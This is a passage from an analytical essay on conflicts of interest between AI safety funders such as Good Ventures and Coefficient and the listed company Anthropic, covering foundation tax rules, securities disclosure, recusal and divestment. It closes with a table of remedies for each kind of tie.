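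At Anthropic's offer price, 2% of the company was worth $30 billion, about three times what Good Ventures seems to have had in total. If Good Ventures has Moskovitz's old stake and that stake is about 0.62% of Anthropic, it could triple the holding and remain exempt. The law limits how much of a company a foundation can own, but the conflict depends mostly on how much of the foundation's wealth is in that company. That is why the Johnson foundation could still have 65% of its endowment in Johnson & Johnson in 1997. Congress also penalised investments reckless enough to jeopardise a foundation's purpose, but that rule doesn't cover donated shares.

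### What outsiders can see

The public tax return is the most useful of the 1969 protections here. Anyone can inspect Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023. A complete return lists the foundation's shareholdings, grants and main contributors, and describes any property they gave. Database summaries usually leave out much of this.

If Moskovitz and Tuna gave their Anthropic shares to Good Ventures in early 2025, the gift should be in the foundation's tax return for the year to June 2025. That return was due by May 2026 even with the usual extension. Private foundations must give copies to anyone who asks, so a request to Good Ventures should settle whether it received the shares. If the gift came after June 2025, as Longterm Wiki's date implies, the return covering it may not appear until May 2027.

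Other kinds of organisation reveal much less.

| Who holds the shares | Shares it owns | Who gave them | Grants it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Public, by company | Public | Public |
| Public charity or advocacy group | Listed shares usually appear only as a total | Usually private | Mostly public |
| Donor-advised fund | Part of the host charity's total | Private | Public for the host, but not by account |
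| Limited liability company | Private | Private | Private |

The limits on business holdings also apply to donor-advised funds, but for a stake of under 1% they matter no more there than elsewhere. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company, so outsiders will see only what Anthropic chooses to publish about it or must now report as a listed company.

Anthropic's listing makes other ties public. While it was private, it could hire its president's husband without having to disclose it publicly. As a listed American company, it must disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a shareholder with more than 5%, or a close relative of any of them has a material interest.

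Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the 33 exhibits filed with Anthropic's prospectus. The proxies give Dario Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders, who may have no say in how Anthropic is run even though they own part of it. Rijo also notes that the company blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, as the rules permit.

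Securities law focuses on people close to the company, so it misses most of the funders. Tallinn, Macroscopic and the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz's old shares almost certainly each own less than 5% of the company, and former board observers are not on the list of related persons. A partial exception is the rule that institutions managing at least $100 million of listed American shares must report them every quarter. The nonprofit may have to name Anthropic in a report as early as February 2027 if it manages its own investments, but if an outside firm manages them, the shares could be reported only as part of that firm's total.

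### Recusal, from the officer to the donor

Recusal works well for Ben, the invented grant officer whose wife owns shares in Larch. A colleague takes over the two applications that affect Larch, and Ben keeps assessing pandemic grants. The colleague must have no tie of their own and must not report to Ben. Coefficient could easily meet both conditions for most of its officers.

Medicine has a milder form of recusal that suits a field with few experts. Bak-Coleman describes the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A safety funder could take technical advice from an Anthropic employee on the same terms. The adviser might still sway the voters, so signed, written advice would help.

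Recusal works less well for senior people. From 2021 Karnofsky could have left every grant concerning Anthropic to Berger, his co-chief executive, but the officers who prepared those grants would still have known that Karnofsky ran the organisation. Many important decisions also aren't about a particular company. When a funder decides how much to spend on technical research and how much on campaigns for regulation, the decision affects Anthropic's future, but there is no grant application from which someone could recuse themselves.

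Recusal fails almost completely when the person with the conflict is a main donor. ProPublica lists Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan as the three directors of Good Ventures in the year to June 2024. If the couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, had recused themselves from a decision about Anthropic, Makan would have made it alone. He is a founder of ICONIQ Capital, an investment firm that led one of Anthropic's later funding rounds. A larger board would help only a little. Good Ventures received $801 million in contributions that year and paid out $377 million for charitable purposes, so anyone who worked for it had good reason to care what its donors thought.

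Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of declining to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. Coefficient may have had ordinary reasons, such as doubting that protests work. But recusing an officer who has a friend at Anthropic could not resolve her accusation, because it is about the organisation.

A donor who wants to step aside has to give up control in advance. Moskovitz could give $100 million to a separate body that would spend $20 million a year for five years on scrutinising frontier companies. He would have no veto, and the body would choose its own staff and successors. If he gave it $20 million each year instead, its staff would start guessing in the first year what might lose them the second year's money. Tallinn gives up only some control through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, since he keeps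 the final decision.

### Selling shares and giving them away

A promise to give shares away later is not divestment. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) uses the words of its title to describe the Anthropic founders' pledge to donate 80% of their wealth. Until the founders hand over their shares, they still own them and can change the plan.

Suppose a donor has $1 billion of Anthropic shares and the price halves. The table shows who bears the loss, assuming the donor's own foundation funds AI safety and the independent charity works on malaria.

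| What the donor did beforehand | Donor loses | Safety budget loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged 80% to the donor's own foundation | $100 million | $400 million in expected gifts |
| Sold the shares for cash | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gave them to the donor's own foundation | Nothing | $500 million |
| Gave them to the independent charity | Nothing | Nothing |

Selling the shares is the cleanest remedy for a financial conflict, because neither the donor nor the foundation then gains or loses when the share price changes. The donor keeps the profit already made, but no later grant can increase it. However, early shareholders usually have to wait some months after a company goes public before they can sell. A foundation that values the shares as a hedge against fast AI progress would also lose that hedge.

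Giving shares to one's own foundation moves the financial conflict from the donor to the foundation. The listing has increased the tax benefit of doing this, because donors can usually deduct the full market value of listed shares given to a private foundation, once they are free to sell them. Future donors from Anthropic will therefore have less reason to prefer a donor-advised fund, and outsiders will see more if they choose foundations instead. The foundation should sell the shares as soon as it receives them, or at least follow a published timetable that nobody can adjust to help the company.

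The charity receiving the shares has to be independent in fact, with no directors in common and the freedom to sell. Coefficient's default of sending AI shares to the Against Malaria Foundation looks good by this standard, but it has a possible flaw. Suppose Good Ventures had planned to give malaria charities $100 million in cash and gives them $100 million of shares instead. That frees $100 million in cash, which it can spend on AI safety. If the shares had doubled in value before the gift, they could have replaced $200 million in cash. The safety programme would then still benefit from Anthropic's rise, but less visibly. Coefficient could prevent this by giving the shares on top of what it would have given anyway, and by publishing enough figures for others to check.

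### Which remedy works for which tie

The table assumes that the funder applies each remedy fully and promptly.

| Tie | Disclosure | Recusal | Giving up the stake or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant officer owns company shares | Removes the secrecy; leaves the interest | Removes the officer's influence on the affected grants; leaves the officer's interest | Selling removes the financial interest; leaves any loyalty |
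| Funder's employee sits on a company's board | Removes the secrecy; leaves two sets of duties | Removes a vote on particular decisions; leaves confidential knowledge | Resigning removes most of the double duty; leaves confidences and friendships |
| Marriage or close friendship | Removes the secrecy, at some cost to privacy; leaves the loyalty | Removes most of the risk from an officer; leaves much of it if the person runs the funder | Selling shares removes the money; leaves the relationship |
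| Main donor owns company shares | Warns applicants; leaves them with few other funders | Removes little unless an independent body takes over the decision and the money | Selling, or giving to an independent charity, removes the future profit; leaves pride in the investment |
| Foundation owns company shares | Shows the size of the conflict; leaves the budget exposed | Removes nothing, because every colleague works for the shareholder | Selling removes the exposure; leaves old ties to the company |
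| Company founders pay for safety work | Shows how much a grantee depends on them; leaves the dependence | An independent body removes their choice of grantees; leaves the hope of future gifts | Selling before giving removes the grants' exposure to the share price; leaves the founders' jobs and loyalties |
| Officer hopes for a job at the company | Removes the secrecy once talks begin; leaves private hopes | Removes the officer's influence once someone knows of the talks; leaves earlier decisions | A binding promise not to take such a job for some years removes most of the incentive; leaves admiration for the company |
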